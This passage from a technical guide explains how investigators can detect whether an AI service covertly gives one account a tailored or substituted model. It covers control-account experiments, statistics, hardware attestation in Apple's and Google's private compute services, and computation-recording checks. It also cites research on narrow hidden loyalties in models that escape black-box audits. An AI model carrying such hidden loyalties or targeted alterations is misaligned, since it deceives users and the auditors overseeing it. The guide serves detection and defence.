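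| Earlier log probabilities | A small change since a known date | Log probability tracking | About 10 one-token requests per check | Few services return log probabilities, and lightly trained adapters can escape |
| Earlier text answers | A small change since a known date | Prompts that nearly tie | Often under 1,500 requests to find a near-tie, then 15 per check | Doesn't work if the service hides the model's reasoning |
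| A trusted service for the claimed model | Complete replacement | Single-token fingerprint | About 120 requests for error rates of 10.6% | Error rates for small changes are unknown |
| A trusted service and samples from likely substitutes | Another model answers some requests | IRIS | 80 requests to detect 30% substitution | Can't separate some related models |

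## Testing whether one account is treated differently

When a user's model has changed, the altered answers may be going to everybody or only to that user. To find out, an investigator has to send the same prompts from the suspected account and from other accounts, called controls. A difference between the suspected account's answers and the controls' answers is evidence of different treatment only if it is larger than the usual differences between ordinary accounts.

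Ordinary accounts can get very different answers to the same prompt. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own chatbots. When asked to recommend companies, the model included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API, where it had no memory of any user, and in 35% of answers in people's own accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, different accounts gave all four possible answers.

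Wang and colleagues attribute this variation to personalisation, in which the services adapt their answers to what they know about each user. Some of it may come from the chat interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that a model's test scores from an API don't reliably carry over to a chatbot. The investigator should therefore use the same interface for every account and turn off as much personalisation as possible.

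### Setting up the comparison

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) provides a good model for the experiment. Each of its experiments included two accounts with identical settings that made the same searches at the same moment. Any difference between their results had to be noise, for example because Google was trying out a new feature on one of them. The researchers counted a difference between other accounts as personalisation only if it exceeded this noise.

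For a hosted model, the investigator could use the suspected account and 20 controls, divided into two sets of ten. The two sets have the same settings, so any differences between them show how much noise to expect. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Match the accounts. Use the same plan, region, app version and model, remove any custom instructions, and turn off memory. Check for anything else that could change the answers, such as a special approval or a link to a parent's account.
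2. Write the prompts, and decide in advance how many to send and what to count, such as refusals. An investigator who keeps sending prompts until a difference appears will probably find one by chance.
3. Put the prompts in random order. Send each one from all 21 accounts at about the same time, in a new conversation.
4. Save every answer in full.
5. Remove the account names, shuffle the answers, and give them to people who don't know which account each one came from. They decide which answers are refusals.

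New conversations matter because one question can affect the answer to the next. Hannák and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then for a clothing shop, and the second set of results included the shop's branches in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after 10 minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

Saving the answers can be difficult. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in five commercial AI agents, used a program to operate the agents' websites because their APIs lacked the long-term memory feature. The researchers logged in by hand to get past the security checks, and the program then sent the prompts. Gemini displays its answers gradually, so the program read each one up to five times, until two readings matched. Without this precaution, an account with a slow connection could seem to get shorter answers than the others.

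Scoring can also go wrong, especially if an AI model does it. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) used one model to look for cases where another disobeyed users' custom instructions. The first model flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the 65 instructions analysed. Two people then reviewed the flagged conversations, and both confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of them. The reviewers agreed 61% of the time. An investigator should give the scorers a written rule and have at least two of them judge each answer. If the scorers don't know which account each answer came from, their mistakes should affect all accounts equally, which makes a real difference harder to see but doesn't create a false one.

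### What two large audits measured

Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers each made 80 searches. Two new control accounts made each search at the same time as the user. The researchers subtracted the differences between the two controls and attributed the remaining differences, in 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's, to personalisation.

The researchers then looked for the cause by creating accounts that differed in one feature, such as age, gender or browser, and making 120 searches a day from each for 30 days. Only logging in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect. The measurements date from 2012 and 2013, so the percentages are weak evidence about search engines today.

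The researchers had a false alarm when nine of the 22 machines they had rented in the same Amazon data centre in Virginia kept getting very different results from the other 13. The nine were receiving British links, apparently because Google had wrongly located them in the UK. Anyone who had tested a suspected account on one of those nine machines and the controls on the other 13 would have found a large difference that appeared every time and had nothing to do with the account.

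Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran a bigger experiment on the social network X, described in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas, descriptions of imaginary users' backgrounds and politics, and opened 80 accounts for each. Twenty accounts showed X the persona's own details. The other 60 formed three groups of 20, each with a different age, gender or location. GPT-4o operated all the accounts and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. Its instructions depended only on the persona, so a systematic difference between the groups had to come from X's response to the changed detail.

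When Morosini and colleagues averaged effects across the personas, 2 of 18 passed the usual 5% threshold, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects passed. Chance alone would produce about 13, so X probably did respond to some of the changes, and a joint test supported this. But nobody can tell which of the 26 effects are real, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory. An investigator with one unusual account similarly can't tell whether the difference is real or due to chance.

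The X accounts were all new, and the researchers warn that X may treat established users differently. Someone investigating a three-year-old account should look for control accounts of about the same age. Friends' accounts would be better than 20 new ones, if the friends aren't likely targets themselves.

The two audits also handled timing differently. Hannák and colleagues sent identical searches at the same moment, which keeps changes over time from affecting the comparison but creates a pattern that a provider could easily recognise. Morosini and colleagues used random times and delays so that X would be less likely to suspend the accounts. A reasonable compromise is to send each prompt from every account within the same half-hour, with a random delay for each account.

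### Shuffling the account labels

Suppose the model refused 25 of 100 prompts from the suspected account and 10 of 100 from one control account. A permutation test shows how often chance would produce a difference this large.

Both accounts refused seven of the prompts and neither refused 72, so those prompts don't help show whether the accounts are treated differently. Of the other 21, the suspected account alone refused 18 and the control alone refused three. If the provider treats both accounts alike, each of those 21 refusals was equally likely to come from either account, so shuffling the account labels on each prompt is like tossing 21 coins. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, comes up about 0.15% of the time.

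For measurements such as the length or quality of an answer, a computer can shuffle the labels several thousand times, as in the two-sample test. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) recommend this method in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* because it needs no theory of how the service works. They also prove that no analysis from outside a service can be guaranteed to detect correctly how it uses a person's data, so an investigator can only reach probabilistic conclusions.

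The 0.15% shows that these two accounts probably differ, but two innocent accounts may differ as well, so the investigator also has to compare whole accounts. Suppose the 20 controls refused between 4 and 16 prompts each. The suspected account, with 25 refusals, is the furthest from the others' average. If all 21 accounts were alike, each would be equally likely to be the furthest out, so the suspected one would be furthest out with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. The experiment needs about 20 controls because with only five, that probability would be 1/6, and the result would be very weak evidence.

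If one of the controls had refused 30 prompts, the suspected account's 25 refusals would no longer stand out, even though the account would still differ clearly from most of the other controls in one-to-one comparisons.

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) studied Google's adverts in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. They ran simulated users in batches and, in the permutation test, compared only those that had run at the same time. An investigator who can't operate 21 accounts at once could do the same, as long as the suspected account takes part in every batch.

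The researchers also had a way to find differences without knowing what to look for. They trained a program on some of the adverts to predict which group of simulated users had seen them, then tested it on other adverts. This revealed that only simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse saw adverts for a particular rehabilitation centre. A similar program could be trained to recognise the suspected account's answers. If it did much better than chance on new answers, and couldn't do the same for individual controls, the account would be worth investigating even if nobody had noticed a difference.

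Datta and colleagues could assign their simulated users to groups at random, so they knew that browsing had caused the different adverts. But an investigator can't randomly assign a real person's account and its history, so the test can show that the account is unusual, but the investigator still has to find out why.

### How many prompts to send

If the accounts' true refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts to send from each is about

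n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here a depends on the false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of b depends on the detection rate, or power, and is 0.84 for 80%. To distinguish a refusal rate of 10% from one of 25%, the investigator needs

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97 prompts from each account.

Combining the answers of all 20 controls only reduces this to 67, because the suspected account's own refusals still vary by chance. The formula also treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but sending the same prompts from both accounts usually makes the test somewhat more sensitive.

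Scoring errors increase the number of prompts the test needs. If the scorers misjudge 10% of the answers at random, the apparent refusal rates rise from 10% and 25% to 18% and 30%. The difference between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 12, and the number of prompts needed doubles to about 195.

An organisation that tests all 200 of its accounts at a 5% false positive rate should expect about ten false alarms even when nobody has altered anything. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% for each account. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across the organisation at or below 5%. The value of a rises to 3.66, so each account needs about 250 prompts, or 50,000 for the whole organisation.

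This correction covers only chance variation in the answers. If eight of the 200 accounts are in a provider's experiment, the test may correctly flag all eight as different.

### Adapting tests for changed models

Some tests for changed or replaced models could also compare accounts. Their developers used them to compare services or dates, so the following is an inference from how the tests work.

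The two-sample test by Gao and colleagues is the easiest to adapt because it already shuffles two batches of answers. The suspected account would supply one batch and a control the other. If the service returns log probabilities, log probability tracking could compare two accounts in the same hour instead of one service in two different weeks. The investigator should first run either test on pairs of controls to see how often it gives a false alarm.

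The test that uses prompts on which two first words nearly tie might be the most sensitive. The investigator would use one control to find five such prompts, then send each 50 times from every account. Chauvin and colleagues found some evidence that near-ties carry over between copies of a model. The odds that a prompt nearly tied were 2.4 times as high if it also nearly tied at another provider of the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if it did so on a different model. Two accounts that reach the same model should therefore share many near-ties. But small differences between servers can also break a tie, and the provider may happen to send the two accounts to different servers.

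These tests work best through an API, so someone who suspects that a chat app treats their account differently would usually have to compare refusals or other features of the answers. Finding no difference through their API account wouldn't rule out different treatment in the app.

### Subjects that the prompts never touch

Suppose a provider makes its model refuse 25% of one user's tax questions instead of the usual 10%, and changes nothing else. If every test prompt is about tax, the investigator needs about 97 prompts from each account to detect the difference. If only one in ten is about tax, the overall refusal rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, and the investigator needs about 6,700 from each account. If none is about tax, the test can't detect the change, however many prompts are sent.

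The biggest weakness of testing from outside is that the investigator usually doesn't know which subject to choose. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits relying on a model's answers mostly missed narrow hidden loyalties in test models.

Replaying the user's own prompts makes the test more likely to cover the subject on which the model may have been altered, but a lawyer's prompts may contain clients' secrets. The provider already has the prompts under the lawyer's account, but replaying them would also reveal them to the owners of the control accounts and to the scorers, and would place copies in 20 more chat histories. The lawyer can reduce the exposure by choosing the least sensitive prompts, replacing names, and scoring the answers with a trusted colleague after somebody else has shuffled them.

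Replacing names can also hide an alteration. If the alteration applies only to questions that mention a particular company, prompts that name an invented company will get normal answers from every account.

Turning memory off creates a similar problem, because an alteration might depend on the stored notes. The investigator can run the experiment once with memory off, then again with memory on and the user's notes copied to the controls. If the suspected account differs only in the second run, something other than the text of the notes may be causing the difference.

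Comparing accounts can fail if the alteration recognises the user from the text of the prompt. If it looks for the name of the lawyer's firm, for example, control accounts that send prompts containing that name also get altered answers, and all the accounts match. To detect this, the investigator has to send two versions of each prompt from the same account, one with the firm's real name and one with the name of a similar firm. A difference could still be innocent, because the model may know more about one firm than the other.

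### What an alarm means

Suppose one account in 100,000 has a tailored model, and a test detects 95% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. That sounds like an excellent test. Among 10 million accounts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 tailored ones, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the others. The chance that a flagged account has a tailored model is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

The comparison with 20 controls is much weaker, because its false positive rate can't be lower than 4.8%. With the same detection rate, the chance that an account was treated differently would be about 0.02% after an alarm.

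The probability of targeting after an alarm depends heavily on how likely targeting was before the test. If the user is in a dispute that gives somebody a strong motive to target them, the investigator might start from a probability of 1%. An alarm from the 0.1% test would raise that to about 91%. The starting figure is a judgement, so the investigator should write it down before seeing the result.

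Repeating the test with new prompts removes most false alarms. Only about ten of the 10,000 accounts flagged by chance would fail again, compared with 90 of the 95 flagged accounts that do have tailored models. The chance that an account failing the test has a tailored model would therefore rise from 0.9% after the first test to 90% after the second.

That calculation assumes that nothing else makes accounts differ. If the provider is also running an experiment on 1% of its users, and the test detects 95% of those differences, about 90,000 accounts in the experiment would fail both tests. The 90 tailored accounts would make up about 0.1% of the total. Repeating the test again wouldn't help, because accounts in the experiment would keep failing. The investigator has to look for ordinary causes directly:

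| Check | Result that suggests an ordinary cause | Result that leaves targeting possible |
|---|---|---|
| Use the suspected account on a control's device and network. | The difference disappears, so the location or device was probably responsible. | The difference stays with the account. |
| Copy its custom instructions and memories to a control. | The control's answers change in the same way. | The control's answers stay normal. |
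| Ask unconnected users to try the prompts that differed most. | Several get the same unusual answers, as they might in an experiment or after a routing fault. | Nobody else does. |
| Repeat the comparison two weeks later. | The controls now give the same answers, as they would after a gradual launch. | Only the suspected account differs. |
| Compare the plan, approvals, notices and model names in the replies. | The provider has disclosed a reason, such as a safety router. | Nothing explains the difference. |

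None of these results is conclusive. For example, an attacker could choose targets by network address, so the first check could make a targeted change look like an ordinary regional one. If an account still differs after all five checks, the evidence of targeting is much stronger than a statistical test alone would give, but the cause could still be a small experiment or an unusual fault.

The investigator should preserve the evidence before running these checks, since changing the settings may remove the difference, and before asking the provider about it. The most useful items are:

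- an export of the account's data, with screenshots of its plan, settings, custom instructions and stored memories;
- every prompt and complete answer, including those that showed no difference, with the exact time and time zone;
- the technical data that came with each answer, especially the model name and any request number;
- the app version, device and network address for each account;
- the original plan for the test, the order of the prompts and each scorer's decisions.

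The investigator can put all this in one archive, compute its hash and send the hash to somebody independent that day. Others can then check that nobody has edited the archive since, although the hash doesn't prove that the answers in it are genuine. The request numbers can help show that they are, because the provider may be able to match them to its own records.

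## Getting proof of which software and model answered

An investigator's saved request numbers are useful only if the provider looks them up and answers honestly. Some services also offer attestation, a statement of which software a server is running, signed with a key in the server's hardware. The user's device can check it before sending a request, so nobody has to infer which software is running from the answers.

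### How attestation works

Attestation depends on measuring software, which here means computing its hash before it runs. A typical check goes like this:

1. When the server starts, code built permanently into a chip measures the next program to run. That program measures the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running.
2. The hardware stores the hashes where later software can't change them.
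3. The server creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected hardware.
4. A signing key in the hardware signs a statement containing the hashes and the public encryption key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The user's device checks the certificate and the signature, then looks for the hashes in a public log of releases.
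6. If it finds them, it encrypts the request with the server's public key. If it doesn't, it sends nothing.

The encryption key has to be in the signed statement. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a genuine server's statement and receive the request on a different machine.

A successful check shows that a server with a certified key was running a version in the log. As with any logged release, that version could still contain a backdoor.

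### What the measurement has to cover

One program can load many different models, so a hash of the program alone says very little about which model answered. To rule out a tailored model, the attestation has to cover five things:

| What to measure | What somebody could do if the attestation left it out |
|---|---|
| Code | Run altered server software that changes some users' answers |
| Weights | Load a fine-tuned copy of the model into the genuine program |
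| Adapters | Add a personal adapter to the genuine weights |
| System prompt | Give the genuine model special instructions for one account |
| Routing rules | Send one user's requests to a different model |

If the log contains both a strong model and a weak one, a router can send one user to the weak model, and the attestation will still be valid. The device therefore has to require a particular model as well as check that the server's software is in the log.

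A hash computed at startup doesn't cover an adapter that the server loads later. The measured software has to refuse any file without an approved hash, or the server has to issue a new statement that covers the adapter.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 a Mac could proofread a text by itself but used PCC to summarise one.

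Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post introducing the service, describes servers built with Apple's own chips. Each server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and the list can't change while the server is running. Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, so its staff have no ordinary way to load other code during an emergency.

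A device using Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) encrypts each request only for nodes whose measurements, which are hashes of their software, match a release in PCC's transparency log. Apple promised to log the measurements of all PCC code and to publish the software itself so that researchers can inspect it. But it allows up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing the software, or until the relevant software update comes out, if that is sooner. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple had seen it.

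Apple also gives researchers tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading releases and running them on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on PCC and up to $1,000,000 for the most serious remote attacks. These rewards give outsiders a reason to look for flaws, but only a few companies have servers that outsiders can examine this closely.

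Examining the software is still difficult because Apple has published the source code for only some components and outsiders can't reproduce the builds. They have to work out what most of the software does from its machine code. When Apple announced the service, the security company Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that an entirely custom and proprietary system makes external audits significantly more complex.

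#### How far this covers models and adapters

According to Apple, the model files on a node have the same integrity protection as the code. This should stop an intruder from quietly replacing the weights on a node's disk. Outsiders may still be unable to check which weights Apple itself put there, because Apple's list of logging commitments mentions measurements of "all code" but not of weights or adapters.

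Some of a node's behaviour can also change after it starts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, has a copy of the table of contents from Apple's revised PCC Security Guide. One chapter covers settings that can change at runtime and "cloud-distributed assets", which both control a node's behaviour between restarts. Another describes an agent that keeps limited information from one request to the next. An investigator should check the guide's appendix on attestation bundles to see whether each model, adapter and setting is measured separately.

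Dittmar and colleagues found that requests from the user's device name the model and adapter that should answer, which makes secret routing harder. They also changed the system prompt from their own Mac, which suggests that at least some of the instructions come from the device. But somebody who could install an altered operating system on one person's phone could make it request a different adapter or skip the attestation check. Apple writes both the server software and the software that checks it, so a user who suspects Apple still has to examine the phone.

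The evidence of which code PCC runs is therefore strong, as long as the hardware is sound, but the evidence of which weights and adapters it uses is weaker. When Apple released its tools for researchers in 2024, they ran demonstration models rather than the one that answers users, so they don't show which weights and adapters PCC uses.

### Preventing the servers from recognising a user

PCC has another defence that doesn't depend on measuring every file. Apple calls it non-targetability: nobody should be able to attack a particular user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system. Apple designed it to protect data, but it should also make a tailored model harder to deliver, because servers that can't identify a user can't look up an adapter made for that user.

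The design has to hide the user's account and network address, and it has to prevent anyone from choosing which node the user reaches.

#### Credentials that Apple can't trace

Apple needs to know that a request comes from an eligible device without learning which one. It uses blind signatures, which let Apple sign a credential without seeing it. The type PCC uses is based on RSA, a long-established method of encryption and signing that calculates with remainders.

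Here is an example with very small numbers. The signer has the public numbers 33 and 3 and the secret number 7.

1. The device chooses 5 as its credential and picks a random number, 2, to disguise it.
2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 7, which the device sends to the signer.
3. The signer raises 7 to its secret power, also 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28.
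4. The device divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, the signature on its credential.
5. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

The signer has seen 7 and 28. When the device later presents 5 and 14, the signer can confirm that the signature is genuine but can't tell which device it belongs to, because another credential disguised with another random number could also have produced the 7. In general, if m is the credential, r the random number, e the public power, d the secret one and N the number that everyone divides by, then

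(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod N),

and dividing by r leaves mᵈ, the ordinary signature on m. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

PCC uses two kinds of blindly signed credential, which Dittmar and colleagues describe as follows:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple's identity service and gets a long-lived token.
2. It presents this token to a separate service, which doesn't know who it is, and gets a batch of one-time tokens.
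3. It attaches a one-time token to each request and puts the long-lived token inside the encrypted part.
4. A gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request on. The node decrypts the request and checks the long-lived token.

#### The relay and the choice of nodes

A network address could still identify the user, so the device sends its requests through a relay that another company operates. The relay can't read the requests, and Apple's servers receive the relay's address instead of the user's. To pick out a user by address, an attacker would have to control both the relay and Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests among the nodes.

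The load balancer gives the device a short list of nodes that are probably ready, and the device encrypts the request for those nodes only. If an attacker controlled 10 of 1,000 nodes and requests were spread evenly, about 1% of every user's requests, including the target's, would reach the attacker's nodes. To receive more of the target's requests, the attacker would have to take over more nodes or influence the list.

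Apple says that outsiders can check the choice of nodes statistically. Suppose there are 1,000 nodes and each list contains 20 of them. If a device makes 200 requests, a given node should appear on about four of its lists. A node that appeared on 20 lists would be very suspicious, because the chance of a fair choice putting any of the 1,000 nodes on that many lists is less than 1 in 100,000. The cause could still be innocent, such as most of the other nodes being busy, so the investigator should compare the lists with those of other devices from the same period.

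None of this hides the request's text from the node that answers it. A model that everyone shares could therefore pass every attestation and still react to one person's name, much as the altered ASUS program recognised its targets.

### What independent researchers found

Dittmar and colleagues took apart the PCC software on a Mac and a research iPhone and presented their results at WiSec, a security conference, in June 2026. They confirmed that the devices used PCC's published protocol, but found several ways in which the handling of tokens differed from its documentation:

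- A one-time token contains a number computed from the long-lived token and a random value called a salt. Anyone with both tokens and the salt can confirm that they belong together.
- The servers accepted one-time tokens from one Mac with a long-lived token from another, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have rejected them.
- The researchers could use the same "one-time" token between two and five times.
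- The node accepted a long-lived token after they had replaced its signature with zeros. It rejected the token only when they altered certain other parts.

The node receives the device's long-lived token with every request, so a compromised node could recognise that two requests came from the same device. The link between tokens doesn't reveal the user's name, but if one of the requests included it, the attacker would know who had sent the other. Apple reduces this risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the node that processes the request.

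The missing signature check matters more to someone trying to establish which software ran. Apple's published source code includes the check, but the servers behaved as if it were switched off. A researcher who had read only the source code would have wrongly concluded that the servers checked signatures. A setting may have caused this, so an attestation needs to cover settings as well as code. An attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token to make a request.

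The researchers found no sign that anybody had used these flaws to single out a user. They reported the flaws to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

They also repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026, got the same results, and concluded that the model hadn't changed. That conclusion is reasonable, but a logged hash of the weights would have been much stronger evidence than the model's answers.

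### The move to Google Cloud and NVIDIA hardware

Apple (2026) announced on 8 June that it was extending PCC to Google's data centres. The new servers run models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini family and handle the most demanding requests, such as ones where the model uses other software. Apple is keeping its own servers too, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*.

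Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the core requirements for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) remain the same, including non-targetability and researchers' ability to verify the software. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. Apple also promised to publish all the programs for inspection.

The hardware is different, though. On Apple's own servers, one company designed the chip, the operating system and the attestation. In Google's data centres, users also depend on three other companies:

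- Google runs the buildings and the machines. Its Titan chip helps to check that each machine has started with the right software.
- Intel makes the main processors. A feature called TDX isolates a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from everything else on the server.
- NVIDIA makes the graphics processors that run the models, and has a similar isolation feature for them.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Confidential computing isolates a program and is meant to protect it even from the server's owner. Apple says it doesn't rely on isolation alone, and applies its transparency rules to everything from the firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware) to the application.

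Involving more companies does not necessarily increase risk. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who had broken only one company's signing system could not forge both attestations. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, so a secretly added machine should have no entry.

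But Apple describes the two-manufacturer rule as a protection for data, so the rule might not apply to a component that could alter an answer without leaking anything. An investigator worried about a tailored model should ask Apple whether the rule covers the loading of weights and adapters.

Apple also said the service would gradually move toward its full set of protections during a summer preview. Anyone investigating an answer from that period would need to find out which protections were working when it was given, because the announcement doesn't establish that all of them were.

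### Google's own service

Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on the company's own processors for requests that a phone can't handle. Google said that an outside auditor had validated the design for the first release, and that it planned to add more transparency and attestation later to allow deeper independent checks.

NCC Group (2025), a security company, did the audit. It spent 21 person-days on the overall design and 20 on the encryption and attestation between Google's front-end servers and the ones that run the model. It spent 44 more on other components, including the relay that hides users' addresses and a transparency log. Google's design therefore resembles Apple's in several ways.

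At launch, Apple's and Google's systems differed mainly in what outsiders could verify for themselves. NCC Group's reviewers saw parts of Google's system that the public couldn't, and their audit is useful evidence about the design and some of its settings in 2025. But an audit can't show which version answered a particular request six months later. Apple's system performs a check for every request and gives researchers the software, but not the kind of inside access NCC Group had to Google's system.

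Apple's approach protects a targeted user better if the log covers the altered component. An auditor may be the better safeguard for things no log covers, such as routing rules, provided the audit includes them and the provider doesn't change them afterwards.

### If the hardware is not sound

With attestation, users trust a chip and whoever certifies it instead of the provider's statements. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one genuine chip can run any software and sign a statement containing the hashes of a logged release, and the user's device cannot detect the substitution.

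The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), whose author supports confidential computing, describes a record of vulnerabilities in the technology that grows every year. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, advises users to adopt it only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs, and to take the remaining risks into account. It also wants providers to let users attest everything that the security depends on. This is a good standard for judging a provider's claims, because an attestation of the application proves little if somebody can alter the firmware underneath it.

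Apple tries to make attacks on the hardware expensive and hard to aim at selected users. It takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again while an observer from outside the company watches. The server gets its certificate only after these checks. According to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's own statement about these controls for the year to 30 April 2026.

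These measures give reasonable protection against a thief or a dishonest employee. They are weaker against Apple itself, because Apple certifies its own hardware and could certify a signing key it made outside any chip. The outside observer and the accountants would make this fraud riskier for Apple, but a user's device couldn't detect it.

### Recording a calculation and checking part of it later

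Another approach is to record some of the model's calculations and repeat them afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, which does this for both fine-tuning and ordinary requests. The model can run on standard graphics processors, and only the later check needs protected hardware.

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. AFTUNE groups neighbouring layers into blocks. For an ordinary request, it works like this:

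1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights in advance.
2. While the model answers, the provider records the numbers that pass between blocks. It stores them and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. Later, the customer picks one or more blocks to check. The provider can't know in advance which ones these will be.
4. Protected hardware at the provider loads the weights and recorded numbers for those blocks and makes sure that they match the hashes.
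5. It repeats the calculation and compares the result with the recorded output.
6. It tells the customer whether the check succeeded, without revealing the weights.

If the provider used different weights, the repeated calculation won't give the recorded output. If it changes the records afterwards, they won't match the hashes. For fine-tuning, AFTUNE also records the training steps, so the customer can check that the provider used the agreed data and didn't stop early.

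#### Cost

Jin and colleagues tested requests on two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights. Recording made answers 4% to 15% slower and used 0.84 to 3.75 megabytes of storage per request. At the lowest figure, a million requests a day would need 840 gigabytes a day. Checking took 6 to 27 seconds, but the provider can do it later without using its graphics processors.

Fine-tuning has a higher overhead. For the smaller model, recording the training on 2,048 examples added 18% to 36% to the time and took up 131 to 201 gigabytes. When only an adapter was trained, recording added 16% or 17% to the time and took up about 115 gigabytes.

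These figures may understate the overhead for a chatbot. Jin and colleagues treat each request as a single pass through the model, but a chatbot makes a separate pass for every token of its answer.

#### Which substitutions it catches

The chance of detecting a change depends on how many blocks it affects and how many the customer checks. If a provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

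Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for fine-tuning the smaller model. For the changes to layers and weights, they assumed that a dishonest provider would confine the alteration to one training step to make it harder to find:

| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training examples | 10% of those that receive the examples | 97.8% |
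| Replaced all the layers with another model's | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replaced 75% of the layers | 20% | 79.6% |
| Altered 20% of the weights | 30% | 51.4% |
| Altered 10% of the weights | 50% | 50.0% |

Reducing each block from four layers to two raises the chance of detecting a complete replacement from 87.3% to 98.0%, but recording takes longer and needs more storage.

A user who suspects a tailored model would check an ordinary request. If another model had answered it, nearly every block should give the wrong result, so checking one block would probably be enough. A narrow alteration is harder to find. If it affects two of a model's 16 blocks, checking five at random will find it only 54% of the time, so a user with serious suspicions should check all 16.

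The comparison also has to allow for small differences in arithmetic between processors, and a dishonest provider could try to hide a change within that allowance. Jin and colleagues found that, with 16-bit numbers, changes large enough to alter an answer could be about as small as the differences between processors. They conclude that checking ordinary requests needs at least 32-bit numbers. Their experiments used 16-bit numbers by default, so the extra time reported above probably doesn't include the time added by switching to 32-bit. They also didn't test whether the system detects an adapter that the provider adds only while answering, and a lightly trained one might be the hardest to detect.

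AFTUNE can show that an answer came from certain weights and a certain input, but the customer must know the whole input to rule out hidden instructions. If the provider adds a system prompt, it must reveal the text or at least commit to a hash of it that it also shows to other users. It must also show all users the same hash of the weights, since it could otherwise publish one hash for the target and another for everyone else.

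AFTUNE is still a research system, and users need the provider's cooperation to use it. Jin and colleagues argue that running a whole large model inside protected hardware is impractical. That may still be true for fine-tuning, but Apple's use of NVIDIA's protected processors suggests that it is now practical for answering requests.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for special hardware. The provider proves mathematically that it calculated an answer from weights with a particular published hash, and the user can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the mathematics is sound, the provider can't fake the proof even if it controls all the hardware.

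The difficulty is the amount of computing. According to Jin and colleagues, the best systems need thousands of times as much computing as running the model. One of them, zkLLM from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take about five days. A provider might do this for one disputed word in a court case, but not for every answer.

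## Using the provider's records, and secret legal orders

Most providers offer no proof of which software or model a user received, so an investigator usually has to ask the provider. A provider with good records can answer in minutes. But it may have made the change itself, or a legal order may forbid it to answer.

### What the records should contain

An auditor, meaning someone who doesn't work for the team that runs the service, needs these records to reconstruct what one user received:

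| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Release hash | Which file the user's device downloaded |
| Signer | Which key approved the file, and who could use that key at the time |
| Approvals | Who proposed the change, who agreed to it and when |
| Rollout group | Which rule or experiment selected this user, and how many others it selected |
| Weights hash and adapter hash | Which model answered, even if somebody replaced a file without changing its name |
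| System prompt hash | Whether two users' requests carried the same instructions |
| Router decision | Which model the user asked for, which one answered, and the rule responsible |
| Active settings | The temperature, filters, stored memories and feature switches in use |

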